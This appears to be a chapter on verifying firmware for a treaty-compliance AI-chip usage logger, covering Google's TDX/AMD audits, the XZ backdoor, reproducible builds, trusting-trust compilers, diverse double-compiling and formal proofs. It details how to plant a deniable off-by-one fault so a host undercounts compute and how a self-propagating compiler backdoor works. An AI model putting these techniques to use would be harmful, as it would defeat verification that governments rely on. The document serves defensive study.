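### Google's reviews of AMD and Intel firmware

Google has reviewed firmware that is more like a usage logger than Windows or a base station is. AMD and Intel sell processors that isolate a cloud customer's data from the company running the machine. This isolation, like a logger, relies on a fairly small trusted program inside a chip whose owner may be hostile. Google runs such machines, and its engineers wanted to know whether the protection worked.

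| Firmware | Results published | Duration | Flaws confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Secure Processor | 2022 | several months | 19 |
| Intel TDX 1.0 | 2023 | nine months | 10 |
| Intel TDX 1.5 | 2026 | five months | 5 |

For the AMD review, the team had the source code and production chips (Forshaw 2022). It found 19 issues, ranging from misused cryptography to memory corruption. The review took several months, according to Google Cloud's *Security through collaboration*. Google Project Zero (2023) reviewed the source code of Intel's equivalent, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), before its release. It found ten vulnerabilities, which Intel fixed before the finished products shipped. The team considered 81 possible lines of attack, according to SecurityWeek.

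*Securing the Unseen* (Cohen and Eads, 2023) describes a flaw in a small loader that runs early in TDX's startup. The loader's only input from the host was the processor state to restore when it finished, so there seemed to be little to attack. A processor keeps a table of addresses to jump to when an instruction fails. The loader switched this table off at the start, but just before exiting, while it still had its special privileges, it installed a table that the host had chosen. Only one of the remaining instructions could fail, and an attacker who controlled the host could make it fail by supplying an invalid address. The processor would then jump to the attacker's code with the loader's privileges. The attacker could hide that code in about 800 bytes of the loader's file that Intel's signature did not cover. The reviewers demonstrated the attack in a simulator because the hardware wasn't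 ready.

A new review can find serious flaws that earlier reviewers missed. Intel and Microsoft spent several months reviewing TDX 1.5 before its release. Google's engineers then reviewed it with Intel for five months in 2025, according to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*. They found five more vulnerabilities and flagged 35 additional items, as Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature* reports. The worst vulnerability would have let an untrusted operator "completely compromise the security guarantees of TDX", according to the researchers, quoted in CRN's *Intel*. Both reviews covered the feature that moves a running virtual machine between computers.

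Treaty delegations could estimate how many flaws they had missed by comparing their lists, with a method ecologists use to count animals. If one team finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m flaws appear on both lists, the total is roughly n₁n₂/m. Two teams that found six and five flaws, with three in common, would estimate ten in all. Together they would have found eight different flaws, so about two would remain. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. A deliberate flaw breaks the second assumption because its author has tried to hide it from everyone.

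### Finding faults that somebody planted

The Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write C code that looked innocent but misbehaved on purpose. In its 2015 task, on nuclear disarmament, two countries want to confirm that an object is a real warhead without revealing its design, so a program compares the object's radiation spectrum with a reference and reports only yes or no. Contestants had to write the comparison so that the country being inspected could get a yes for a fake. The winning program had two files that each looked correct alone but used the same name for different number formats. The program therefore misread numbers passed between the files, and the comparison lost most of its accuracy.

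The contest shows that a short inspection program can contain a deliberate fault that looks like correct code or an innocent mistake. It does not measure how likely reviewers are to catch such a fault, because the judges rewarded the best disguises and did not run a controlled test of reviewers.

The same trick could fit into the example logger. It accepts a 32-byte random number from the inspector, which the host's network delivers. In C, the copying code might be

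`for (i = 0; i <= 32; i++) nonce[i] = input[i];`

The loop should use `<`. With `<=` it copies 33 bytes, and the last one overwrites the next byte in memory. Suppose the usage reading that the logger is about to sign is stored there, most significant byte first. The host can then set that first byte by appending a 33rd byte to the inspector's message. Each increment of the byte represents 2⁵⁶, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, operations, and an accelerator at full speed raises it by about 20 an hour. A host that raised it by only ten an hour would halve its logged usage. If reviewers found the error, the programmer could call it a typing mistake, and nobody could prove otherwise.

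Reviewers can look for broken rules instead of suspicious-looking code. Cohen and Eads recommend invariant analysis, in which reviewers write down a property that must always hold, then search for any way to violate it. In AMD's chip, for example, every component had to agree on which virtual machine owned each page of memory. The team found that one component kept an outdated copy of the ownership record after startup, and they used that copy to write to memory that should have been protected. The logger's specification already states such properties. A reviewer checking that only the usage counter can change a reading would have to examine every write to nearby memory, and would reach the faulty loop even if it looked harmless.

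Writing the firmware in Rust also helps. A Rust compiler would reject the contest winner's mismatched types, and an ordinary Rust version of the copying loop would stop with an error at the 33rd byte. The inspector would see the resulting gap in the log.

Publishing source code does not guarantee that anyone will notice a planted fault. In 2024 a trusted volunteer added a backdoor to XZ Utils, a compression program that many Linux systems use. The attacker hid the malicious code in the public source, in files that looked like test data, and put a step needed to activate it only in the packaged releases. An engineer discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins had become about half a second slower. Once the engineer raised the alarm, people around the world could use the public source to trace the attack within days.

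### Giving an adversary a list of bugs

Vendors have long objected that a government may read their source code to attack other customers. In 2016 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) wanted to sell its ArcSight program in Russia, so it let Echelon, a company that tests software for Russian government agencies, examine the source code. The Pentagon was using ArcSight to detect attacks on its networks. When the review became public in 2017, critics warned that Russia could have learned how to keep the program from detecting attacks. HPE answered that the testers had worked at a site it controlled and could not take code away. Nobody has publicly traced an attack to the review, but in 2018 Congress passed a law requiring the Pentagon's suppliers to disclose such access.

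Reading-room rules protect a vendor's trade secrets much better than they protect its customers, because a reviewer can remember a vulnerability without a copy of the code. The loader flaw in TDX, for instance, can be described in a few sentences.

Reporting a flaw to the vendor can also inform a government. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it, often before a fix exists. If a treaty laboratory told a Chinese company about a flaw in its firmware, these rules could require the company to give the Chinese government the details within two days. Britain's procedure raises a similar concern about the inspecting government. HCSEC reported its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, so the NCSC, which is part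 of an intelligence agency, always had them as early as the manufacturer. The NCSC could also delay telling Huawei the details of a flaw of national importance. HCSEC Oversight Board members disclosed that this had happened in 2019.

Supporters of open publication reply that the host and the inspector's government have the strongest motives to exploit a logger, and that both would demand access under any treaty. They could read the code in a reading room, while the university researchers and independent engineers who would report a flaw to everyone could not. Cohen and Eads argue that publishing such firmware would build confidence in it, and Intel has put the TDX source online. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Finds Flaws in Intel TDX After Nine-Month Audit* reports that Google supported letting outsiders build the code verifiably.

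Intel fixed the flaws before it published, and a treaty could follow the same order. The delegations would review the logger in private for a few months and exchange their findings on a fixed date. The vendor would then repair the code, and everyone would see the repaired version before any chip used it. Flaws found later would still be dangerous until hosts installed a fix. For a program this small, that risk seems worth taking to get evidence that every government can check.

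The case for publishing the rest of an accelerator's firmware is weaker because that code is much larger and can reveal how the chip works. Laboratories could confidentially examine the parts that interact with the usage counter. Baker and colleagues take a similar approach to hardware, listing open-source, highly vetted designs for secure boot and other security features among the research that verification needs. Vendors could add these designs to chips that otherwise remain proprietary.

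### How AI changes the balance

AI lets both reviewers and attackers search for flaws faster. In its report on TDX 1.5, Google says that conventional source-code analysis tools produced few findings, and that its engineers also tried using off-the-shelf language models, including Gemini Pro, to find vulnerabilities and related variants. That was in 2025, and the models available at the end of 2026 are far more capable.

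Faster searching for flaws probably favors the honest parties when the logger is small and open. A few hundred lines contain a limited number of mistakes, and each government can have its own AI models read them repeatedly before deployment, then again whenever a better model appears. In a large body of firmware, reviewers may fix hundreds of flaws and still miss one that an attacker can use. Faster searching therefore strengthens the argument for keeping the trusted program small.

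Reading rooms are poorly suited to this kind of work. A visiting delegation would want to use its best model, which may need a rack of accelerators and may be a state secret. The vendor would not let its source code leave the room to reach that model, and the delegation would have little reason to trust a model the vendor provided. The parties could build a sealed computer that erased everything except an agreed report, but they would then have another machine to audit. Publishing the code avoids the problem because each government can examine it with its own model on its own computers.

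AI also helps saboteurs. A dishonest vendor could generate thousands of variants of a planted fault, run the public models on each one, and keep a variant that none of them flagged. Inspectors can respond by using models the vendor cannot access and changing their methods without notice. They might still miss the fault, so a proof that covers every possible input becomes more valuable as faults become better hidden.

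Secrecy has also lost some of its value because AI can reconstruct readable source code from a binary, which used to take specialists months or years for a large program. An AI agent can now propose source code, compile it, compare the result with the original and correct the differences, repeating these steps without a person checking each one. The host already has the chips, so if it can extract their firmware, it may be able to read the code without the vendor's permission. Encrypting the stored firmware makes extraction harder, but the chip must decrypt the code to run it, and a well-equipped laboratory can attack the chip at that point.

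Inspectors could also use AI to reconstruct source code from the binary on a sampled chip, then check whether it behaves like the code their reviewers approved. The reconstruction could contain mistakes, but an instruction that halved every reading would have to appear somewhere in it, even if the vendor's published source omitted that instruction.

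## Rebuilding the binary and comparing it

If inspectors have the source code that their reviewers approved, they can compile it themselves and compare the result with the vendor's binary. This is a more direct way to learn what the chip runs than reconstructing source code from its binary. Until someone makes this comparison, the reviewers know only that a sound program exists, and the vendor could be shipping a different one.

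Attestation doesn't link the binary to its source code, because the chip measures only the binary. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing secret AI models inside protected computers. It notes that without a reproducible build, a user can tell that such a computer is running some fixed software, "but not which software". Huawei's British laboratory had much the same problem in the years when it could not match binaries to source.

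A build is reproducible if everyone who repeats it gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. This standard is strict, but it lets officials who can't program compare binaries by checking whether their hashes match.

### The part of xz that was missing from the repository

The XZ Utils backdoor relied on a difference between the source in the project's public repository, which records every change, and the source in the separate release archives that Linux distributions compiled. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) traced the backdoor's activation to an extra line, present only in the archive, in a script that prepares the source for compiling. The line triggered commands hidden in supposed test files, which no test in the first affected release used. These commands altered the build instructions so that the finished library contained the attacker's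 code.

The commands took effect only if the build targeted Linux on an x86-64 processor, used the GNU compiler and linker, and was making a package in one of two common formats. An engineer who compiled the archive by hand would have got a clean library. Freund thought the packaging condition was probably meant to frustrate investigators.

Rebuilding would have caught this only if the rebuilders had started from the right source. Repeating a distribution's build from the archive would have produced the same backdoored library and a matching hash, whereas building from the repository would have produced a clean library and a mismatch. Auditors therefore have to agree on exactly which files count as the source, which can be hard to establish afterwards. Reproducible Builds (2026), the newsletter of a project that promotes the practice, summarizes a study of 2,984 Python packages in which version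 labels did not reliably identify the repository files matching the release in 15 percent of cases. For a logger, the parties can avoid the problem by hashing the files their reviewers read and compiling only those files.

### Why honest builds differ

Two people who compile the same source often get different binaries even if nobody has tampered with anything, and a single timestamp in the binary is enough to cause this. Many computers store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, so 09:00:00 UTC on December 1, 2026 is 1,796,115,600, which is held in memory as the four bytes 144, 140, 14 and 107. One second later, the first byte is 145 and the others are the same.

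A toy hash function illustrates the next step. It starts with a running value of zero. For each byte, it adds the byte to the running value, squares the sum, and keeps the remainder after division by 9,973 as the new running value.

| Byte added | Build at 09:00:00 | Build at 09:00:01 |
|---|---|---|
| 144 or 145 | 790 | 1,079 |
| 140 | 7,222 | 9,957 |
| 14 | 1,446 | 4 |
| 107 | 8,316 | 2,348 |

A SHA-256 hash has 64 hexadecimal digits, and typically about 60 of them change if the binary changes at all. The inspector therefore can't tell from the hashes whether two binaries differ by one second in a build timestamp or by an instruction that halves every reading.

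Programmers know most of the causes of such differences, and each has a remedy.

| Cause | How it changes the binary | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | Tools write the current time into their output | Set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a variable that gives every tool the same fixed time |
| File order | Different systems list the files in a folder in different orders | Sort the list before compiling or linking |
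| Paths | The compiler records the folder that held the source | Use the same folder name everywhere, or remove it from the output |
| Tool versions and settings | Another compiler version chooses different instructions | Identify every tool by its hash and record every setting |
| Parallel work | Parts of the program finish in a different order each time | Join the parts in a fixed order, or compile them one at a time |
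| Random identifiers | Some compilers invent names for internal use | Give the random-number generator a fixed starting value |
| Embedded signatures | Only the vendor has the key | Keep signatures outside the compared image |

These remedies depend on complete records. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes a build that gives the same result under known conditions from one whose conditions an outsider can recover from the published binary. In *They don't care about this* (2026), Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues tried to rebuild programs for enclaves, protected areas of a processor whose contents users check by attestation. One Microsoft program matched only after its developers revealed the folder name on their build machine. Another program's hash changed when the team built it on a different type of file system.

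Signatures and certificates caused failures that no record could fix. Secret Network, a blockchain platform, signed its enclave with an undisclosed key, and outsiders could never reproduce the enclave's measurement because the signature affected it. Two other programs created a new certificate during every build and included it in the measured image. Wilde and colleagues note that the developers could have supplied the certificates after attestation instead.

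### A protocol for two hostile governments

Suppose the American and Chinese governments must agree on the binary for a logger made by a vendor in one of their countries. They could proceed as follows.

1. Agree on the inputs. The two sides list the source files, compiler, linker, libraries, build script and settings, with a hash for every file. Both sign the list.
2. Build separately. Each government obtains the files, checks their hashes and compiles the firmware on its own machines, disconnected from any network.
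3. Commit to a result. Each government hashes its binary to get x, chooses a long random number r, and sends the other side H(x, r). The vendor does the same with the binary it plans to ship. Nobody reveals x until all three commitments have arrived, so nobody can save effort by copying another party's answer.
4. Compare. All three reveal x and r. If the three values of x are equal, the governments adopt the binary and calculate its reference value.
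5. Resolve any difference. The parties exchange binaries and run diffoscope, a program that unpacks two files and locates the bytes where they differ. They trace the difference to an input, correct the list, and both build again from the beginning.
6. Attach signatures. The vendor and both governments sign the agreed image, and the vendor stores the signatures in a separate block that does not form part of it.

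This would expose the altered build machine in the earlier example, whose compiler added an instruction that halved the log. The governments' builds of the same source would lack that instruction, so their hashes would not match the vendor's.

At the fifth step, accepting a difference because it looks harmless would be a mistake for a logger. The governments would have to trust whatever program decides which differences matter, and a dishonest vendor could study that program's rules and choose a difference that they permit. Ordinary software projects have good reason to accept harmless differences, because exact matches can be rare. In another study that Reproducible Builds summarizes, two automated services rebuilt popular Python packages, and under a fifth of the results were identical to the published files. A program that ignores unimportant differences classified 60 percent of one service's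 rebuilds and 79 percent of the other's as equivalent, provided the source was also equivalent.

Other treaty members can repeat the build without anyone's permission. Trask and colleagues note that a single honest rebuilder can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch. In June 2026, Reproducible Builds described a tool that lets a Debian computer install a package only if a chosen number of independent rebuilders have reproduced it. A treaty should require every participating government to confirm a match, since a majority could consist of allies. A government might then falsely report a mismatch to cause delay, but the others could ask it to repeat the build in front of them.

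The protocol requires each government to have its own copy of the source. If visitors instead compiled the code in a reading room, they would be using the vendor's computer, which could discard their result and display a stored copy of the shipped binary.

### A compiler that hides its own sabotage

Both governments could follow the protocol and still get the same compromised binary if they used the same sabotaged compiler. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how such a compiler could work without leaving any trace in source code.

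The attack works because many compilers compile themselves. Developers write a C compiler in C, then use the old binary to compile the new source. A binary can therefore pass on information that the source no longer contains. Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, gave the harmless example of a new symbol for the vertical tab, character number 11. The programmer writes the number 11 into the compiler's source once and compiles it. Afterwards the source can define the symbol in terms of itself, because the installed binary already contains the number.

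To plant a backdoor the same way, the attacker adds two pieces of code to the compiler's source. One looks for the program that checks login passwords and makes it accept a secret password as well. The other looks for the compiler's own source and inserts both pieces again. The attacker compiles this version, installs the binary, and deletes the additions from the source. Anyone who then compiles the clean compiler source with the installed binary gets another sabotaged compiler.

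An attacker could make the compiler target the line of the logger that reads the usage counter instead of the password program. Every government that built the logger with this compiler would get a version that recorded half the usage, and all their hashes would match.

Thompson's original version of the attack, which *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (research!rsc, 2023) reproduces in a simulator, takes only 99 lines of code and a 20-line script. The clean compiler is 10,724 bytes long and the sabotaged one is 12,918. When the sabotaged compiler compiles the clean source, the result is again 12,918 bytes. In the 1970s Thompson let another group at his company copy a version with a bug that made the compiler grow slightly each time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth, a clue that a more careful attacker would not leave, and eventually broke the backdoor's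 ability to reproduce.

Criminals have used a simpler form of the attack. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes how a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools added malicious code to an estimated 4,000 or more iPhone apps in 2015. The apps' developers had downloaded the tools without realizing they were fake.

### Checking one compiler with another

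Diverse double-compiling can detect Thompson's attack. Henry Spencer proposed the idea in 1998, and *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) developed and tested it. Let A be the binary of the suspect compiler, s its published source, and T a different compiler for the same language. Let C(s, T) be the binary produced by compiling s with T. In the simplest case, where the developers used the compiler to compile itself, the test has three steps.

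1. Compile s with T to get B₁ = C(s, T).
2. Compile s again, this time with B₁, to get B₂ = C(s, B₁).
3. Compare B₂ with A, bit for bit.

B₁ will usually differ from A, because T and A translate programs into different instructions. But if A was honestly compiled from s, then A and B₁ both carry out the procedure written in s. They should therefore produce the same output from the same input, just as two calculators with different circuits give the same sum. Here the input is s itself, so an honestly compiled A is identical to B₂.

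If A contains Thompson's backdoor, it has code that s does not describe. T should not add that code to B₁, so B₂ won't contain it either, and the comparison with A will fail. For the compiler in the simulator, B₂ should be 10,724 bytes if T lacks the backdoor, while A is 12,918 bytes.

When the developers built A with some other compiler, the first step uses that parent compiler's source instead of s. The rest of the test is the same.

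The test assumes that T translates the source correctly and contains no sabotage that affects the test. The compiler described by s must always give the same output for the same input, although T need not. Nobody may swap the files during the test, and the machines that run it must run the programs faithfully. Wheeler wrote these conditions in formal logic. A computer-checked proof shows in 19 steps, from five assumptions, that a match means A corresponds exactly to its source. Another proof shows that a match will occur when no part has been sabotaged and the compiler's output is predictable.

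A mismatch is harder to interpret, since any of the assumptions may have failed. In Wheeler's test of tcc, a small C compiler, the binaries first differed because of a bug and because the compiler left random data in two unused bytes. They matched after repairs. Wheeler then used Intel's compiler to check a version of GCC, a large industrial compiler, and got an exact match after correcting for a recorded file path and for code that had not been fully rebuilt. A sabotaged Lisp compiler failed the test, and the differences showed that it treated a login program specially.

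This method suits governments that distrust one another because each can choose its own T and keep the choice secret until the test is over. The attacker must sabotage A long before the test, without knowing which compilers the governments will use. T can be slow, old, or designed for another kind of processor, and a government could write one itself. The governments can also run their tests on different machines. China could use domestic Loongson processors, whose architecture Debian added to its archive in 2026, and the United States could use Intel processors.

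### Starting from 357 bytes

The governments still have to obtain T, which is normally built by an earlier compiler too. Bootstrapping avoids this regress by starting with a program small enough for people to check its machine code by hand. Each program then builds a slightly more capable one from readable source code, until the result is a modern compiler.

GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, used to build its packages starting from a collection of existing binaries. *Reduced Binary Seed Bootstrap* (2018) gives their total size as about 250 megabytes and calls inspecting them "next to impossible". *The Full-Source Bootstrap* later announced that Guix could now build more than 22,000 packages starting from a 357-byte program.

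This program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the byte each pair represents. Its own source is a list of such pairs with comments, so a person can look up every instruction in the processor's manual and confirm that the binary contains the same bytes. According to GNU Guix, hex0 builds a second program, hex1, which helps build a series of simple assemblers and linkers. These lead to M2-Planet, a basic compiler, which builds the C compiler GNU Mes. The series then continues through more conventional compilers.

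The hand-checked program still runs on a processor and an operating system that nobody has checked by hand. Governments can reduce the risk that either has been sabotaged by repeating the process on unrelated systems. In February 2026 Reproducible Builds reported on pnut, a C compiler that can build itself and tcc from readable source using any standard Unix command shell. Different people have written many such shells, so an attacker would have trouble sabotaging them all.

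A bootstrapped compiler also makes a good T for diverse double-compiling, which can in turn check the tools used in bootstrapping. Developers have checked Mes this way by compiling it on three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC, and got identical binaries each time. Wheeler calls the result encouraging but limited, because the distributions share many components and all three tests used GCC.

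### Why a small logger costs less to check

A large application may use hundreds of outside libraries, and *Kettle* (2026) warns that any unreproducible component breaks the guarantee. The example logger needs only a few source files, a cryptographic library and one compiler. It compiles in seconds without parallel work, so the governments can repeat the build hundreds of times, varying the clock, folder and file order to find anything that still affects the result.

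The compiler can be small too. Much of the code in an industrial compiler makes the compiled programs faster, and a logger that takes one reading a minute doesn't need to be fast. The parties could use a simple compiler close to the start of the bootstrap series, or one with a mathematical proof of correctness. As a last resort, they could read the binary. A few hundred lines of C might become several thousand machine instructions, which a team could compare with the source in weeks.

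Writing the firmware in Rust would prevent many memory errors, but Rust's compiler is far larger than tcc. Its developers write it in Rust and build each version with the previous one, so getting to it from a 357-byte seed takes a much longer chain of builds. Thompson's attack also works on the Rust compiler, and Wheeler's page links to a demonstration. For firmware this short, rivals may find simple C with a formal proof easier to accept. If they prefer Rust, they can build its compiler from the seed once and use the result for every later release.

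### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Large projects have made reproducible builds routine for ordinary software. In a stress test of Debian's next release, forky, 36,485 packages (95.4 percent) gave identical results on standard PC processors, and another 3.3 percent compiled but gave different results, according to a Reproducible Builds dashboard. A separate service uses the recorded build conditions to try to reproduce the packages that users actually receive, as Gevers (2026) explains in *Re*, a message from Debian's release team. That service was reporting success rates above 98 percent in May 2026, according to Borisov in *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*.

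That month, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the distribution "must ship reproducible packages". Debian now keeps new packages out of the next release if it can't reproduce them, and also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Developers can still ask for exceptions.

Results are much worse for enclaves, even though their users depend on measurements. Of the 115 deployments that Wilde and colleagues studied, only 27 came with both source code and a reference to compare against. The team reproduced ten, three of them with information the developers had not published. The other 105 (91 percent) failed or could not be tested. Ten of the 12 developers they interviewed neither prioritized reproducibility nor considered it during development. The technical obstacles were mostly ordinary, so a treaty that required reproducibility for approval could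 probably achieve a far higher rate.

Some firmware already meets the standard or is close to it. A public page shows the results of independent attempts to rebuild images of OpenWrt, a widely used system for internet routers. Wilde and colleagues used only public instructions to reproduce TamaGo, which lets developers write firmware in the Go language without an operating system. They also reproduced a newer version of Secret Network for AMD processors, but on Intel's newer enclaves only two of its five measurements matched, and the developers did not explain why.

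A build that works today may fail in a few years. Reproducible Builds reports that researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid store had previously reproduced. Of these, 83 percent compiled, and 94 percent of those were still identical, so about 78 percent could still be reproduced. Most of the compilation failures came from missing components. AI chips can stay in service for years, so each government should store its own copy of every input on the signed list, including the compiler and the system that runs it.

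### Closed firmware and faithful copies of flaws

Outsiders can't rebuild firmware without its source code. Trask and colleagues rebuild most of the software in their system, but not the processor's microcode, which helps carry out its instructions, or the firmware of its security processor. They trust AMD or Intel for these. They argue that the risk is limited because every customer gets the same closed code, so the operator of one machine can't change it to attack a particular user. This argument is weaker under a treaty, because the vendor's government might want every logger to undercount, or identical code could change its behavior on a trigger that only one host knew.

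Running the logger on a separate processor with published firmware would reduce this problem, since the designers could leave little or no closed code beneath the logger.

Researchers have proposed ways to check a build without repeating it, which might help with code that a vendor won't release. One is to compile the program inside an enclave that signs a hash of the binary, but inspectors would then have to trust the enclave's manufacturer. Ron and Monperrus, whose work Reproducible Builds described in February 2026, instead run the compiler in a way that also produces a cryptographic proof that the binary came from a given source and compiler. In principle, a vendor could use such a proof without publishing the source, but someone the inspectors trust would still have to read it.

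Rebuilding also preserves every mistake in the approved code. If reviewers missed the `<=` in the loop that let a host overwrite part of the usage reading, the US and Chinese governments would compile the same faulty binary, find that their hashes matched, and sign it.

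## Proving properties of the firmware mathematically

A test would reveal the `<=` error in the copying loop only if somebody thought to send 33 bytes instead of 32. Formal verification can find faults that nobody thought to look for, because it requires a computer-checked proof that the program meets a written specification for every possible input and every order of events. It also suits governments that distrust one another, because each can check the proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

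### What a proof is made of

Verification starts from a specification in formal logic, such as the example logger's five properties. It also needs a model of the machine, a mathematical description of what each instruction does. In the model, the RISC-V instruction that adds two registers puts the sum in a third register, moves the processor on to the next instruction, and changes nothing else. The organization that maintains RISC-V publishes such a model. A person or a program then writes the proof, a series of logical steps that lead from the model and the firmware to the specification. Finally, a checker compares each step with a short, fixed list of rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks one.

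In Lean, a language for writing such proofs, a very small one looks like this:

`theorem save (m n : Nat) (h : m ≤ n) : m ≤ n + 1 := Nat.le_succ_of_le h`

The text before `:=` is the claim that, for any whole numbers m and n, if m is at most n, then m is also at most n + 1. The text after `:=` is the proof, which cites one fact from Lean's library. If somebody changed the claim to m ≤ n − 1, the checker would reject the proof because the cited fact would no longer match.

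Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is mechanical. The software that searches for proofs can be large and unreliable because the checker will catch its mistakes. According to de Moura's *Lean* (2026), the part of Lean that people must trust is a small kernel, and users can export proofs and check them with other programs.

Some tools, such as SPARK for the Ada language and Verus for Rust, offer less to check. They break a proof into many small questions and pass them to an automatic solver, which answers only that no counterexample exists. A suspicious government has little way to check that answer. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp 2026) describes a system that accepts such an answer only with a certificate that a simple program can check. Suppose a program could fail only if four conditions held at once: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y", and "not x or not y". The certificate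 needs two steps. The first two conditions force x to be true, whatever y is. If x is true, the third condition requires y to be true and the fourth requires it to be false, so the four conditions cannot all hold. The checker follows these steps without searching.

### Checking a rival's proof

Suppose a Chinese vendor delivers the logger's binary with a proof of the five properties. American engineers can write their own checker from the published rules of logic and run it on their own computers. They don't need to know who wrote the proof or why. George Necula proposed this idea, called proof-carrying code, in 1997. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) describes it as asking an untrusted producer to prove that code satisfies the consumer's safety policy.

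A code review can't be handed over in this way. If ten Chinese experts report that they read the source code and found nothing wrong, an American official has only their word for it.

The checker can have faults of its own. Philipp found errors in three proof checkers and five solvers that let false claims through. In one test of the project's own checker, somebody swapped two calls in its code so that it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. The altered checker still passed verification, because the proof of its correctness did not yet cover the printed verdict.

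The project's main defense is to run two separately written checkers for most types of certificate, so that a false certificate gets through only if both accept it. AI agents wrote both checkers, and those working on the second could read the theory behind the first. Checkers from two rival governments would probably have less in common. Each government should also test its checker with false proofs to make sure it rejects them.

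### Sequence numbers that never fall

The order property requires that the logger's entry numbers never decrease, even if the host repeatedly cuts the power. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that must hold at the start and after every step.

Let n be the number of the latest entry in the memory that survives a power cut. Let m be the highest number that the logger has signed so far. The program doesn't need to store m, which exists only in the proof. The invariant is

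m ≤ n

A new chip starts with m = n = 0, so the invariant holds at first. After that, three kinds of events matter.

- **Save.** The logger forms the next entry and saves it. This raises n to n + 1 and leaves m alone. If m ≤ n held before, m ≤ n + 1 holds now, by the Lean theorem above.
- **Sign.** The logger signs the saved entry, which has number n. Because m ≤ n, this number is at least as high as any it has signed before. Now m equals n, so the invariant still holds.
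- **Reset.** A power cut erases the working memory, but n survives and m does not change. When the chip restarts, the logger signs the saved entry again, which is another Sign step.

Since each event preserves the invariant, any sequence of events does too, including any number of power cuts at moments the host chooses. The logger also can't sign two different entries with the same number, because it changes the saved entry only in a Save step, which raises n.

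A failed proof usually shows where the fault is. If a programmer made the logger sign before saving, signing would raise m to n + 1 while n stayed the same, and the invariant would break at that line. This mistake would give a host two versions of entry 413.

Whole numbers in Lean have no upper limit, but a processor stores each number in a fixed number of bits. If the programmer stored the entry number in 16 bits, adding one to 65,535 would give zero and the Save step would fail. At one entry a minute, the fault would first appear after 45 days, so a month of testing would miss it. With 64 bits, the proof succeeds if the logger never writes more than 1.8 × 10¹⁹ entries, a number it would take about 35 trillion years to reach.

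### Output that depends only on declared inputs

Confidentiality is harder to test than order, because it concerns what the host's secrets do not affect. Let d be the logger's declared inputs and s everything else in the chip, including the host's models and data. The requirement is

Out(d, s) = Out(d, s′) for every d, s and s′

Changing the secrets must never change the output. Computer scientists call this noninterference.

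A tester cannot detect a leak of the host's secrets from a single run. If the firmware replaced the last binary digit of each usage reading with one bit of the host's model, each reading would be wrong by at most one operation in about 10¹⁸, and the log would look normal. To detect the leak, the tester would have to run the logger twice, with the same declared inputs but different secrets, and compare the results.

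Testing every such pair is impossible. The firmware might leak only after a particular 128-bit pattern passes through the accelerator, and there are 3.4 × 10³⁸ such patterns. A tester who had tried a billion patterns a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about one in 800 billion of them. Chipmakers have the same difficulty with malicious circuits. CCC and SRC's *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors*, a 2013 workshop report, notes that chipmakers focus on whether a chip does what it was designed to do and neglect the question "Does it do anything else?"

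A proof can cover every pair by using an invariant about two imaginary copies of the chip that have the same firmware and declared inputs but different secrets. The invariant is that both copies are about to execute the same instruction and hold the same values in every register and memory cell the logger uses. If an instruction adds two of those registers, both copies get the same sum, so the invariant still holds. If an instruction loads a value from the accelerator's memory, the copies may get different values, and the proof fails there. It also fails if a secret affects which path the program takes. For this logger, the proof has to check several thousand instructions instead of 3.4 × 10³⁸ patterns.

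### The nearest real systems

Nobody has published a verified usage logger, but researchers have verified counterparts of most of its parts.

| System | What its developers proved | Main things left to trust |
|---|---|---|
| HACL* | Cryptographic functions compute what the standards require and are memory-safe | The translation to C, the C compiler, the processor |
| DICE* | Boot firmware correctly measures the next program and derives its keys and certificates | The compiler, the microcontroller |
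| seL4 | A kernel follows its specification and keeps programs' data apart | The hardware, startup code, timing |
| CompCert | Compiled code behaves as its C source requires | The assembler, the linker, the processor model |
| Knox | A password token follows its specification down to the circuit design | Manufacture, physical attacks |
| Parfait | A signing device reveals only what its specification allows | Manufacture, physical attacks |

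HACL* could supply the logger's hash and signature functions. Mozilla has used code from it in Firefox since 2017. DICE* implements a standard procedure for measured boot, in which each stage of startup measures the next. Its developers put it on an ordinary microcontroller in 2021 and found that verification added little or nothing to the code size or startup time.

The seL4 kernel could isolate a logger from other software on the same processor, but its proof of confidentiality assumes a suitable configuration and doesn't cover leaks through timing. In 2013 researchers extended the kernel's correctness proof from the C source to a binary produced by an ordinary compiler, but they left out the instructions that control hardware through special registers. A logger's proof would have to cover those instructions, because the logger's most important task is reading a hardware register.

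CompCert is a C compiler with a mathematical proof that the compiled code behaves as the source code specifies. Xavier Leroy and colleagues needed about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof for an early version. A government that has verified the firmware's C source can use CompCert's proof to extend the result to the compiled code, without relying on an industrial compiler.

Knox and Parfait, both developed at MIT, come closest to covering the whole device. Both are for hardware security modules, small devices that hold a secret key and perform a few operations with it. The Knox team verified a one-time-password token consisting of 360 lines of C and assembly language and 2,950 lines of the circuit language Verilog. The token's specification is 10 lines long, not counting the definition of the password algorithm.

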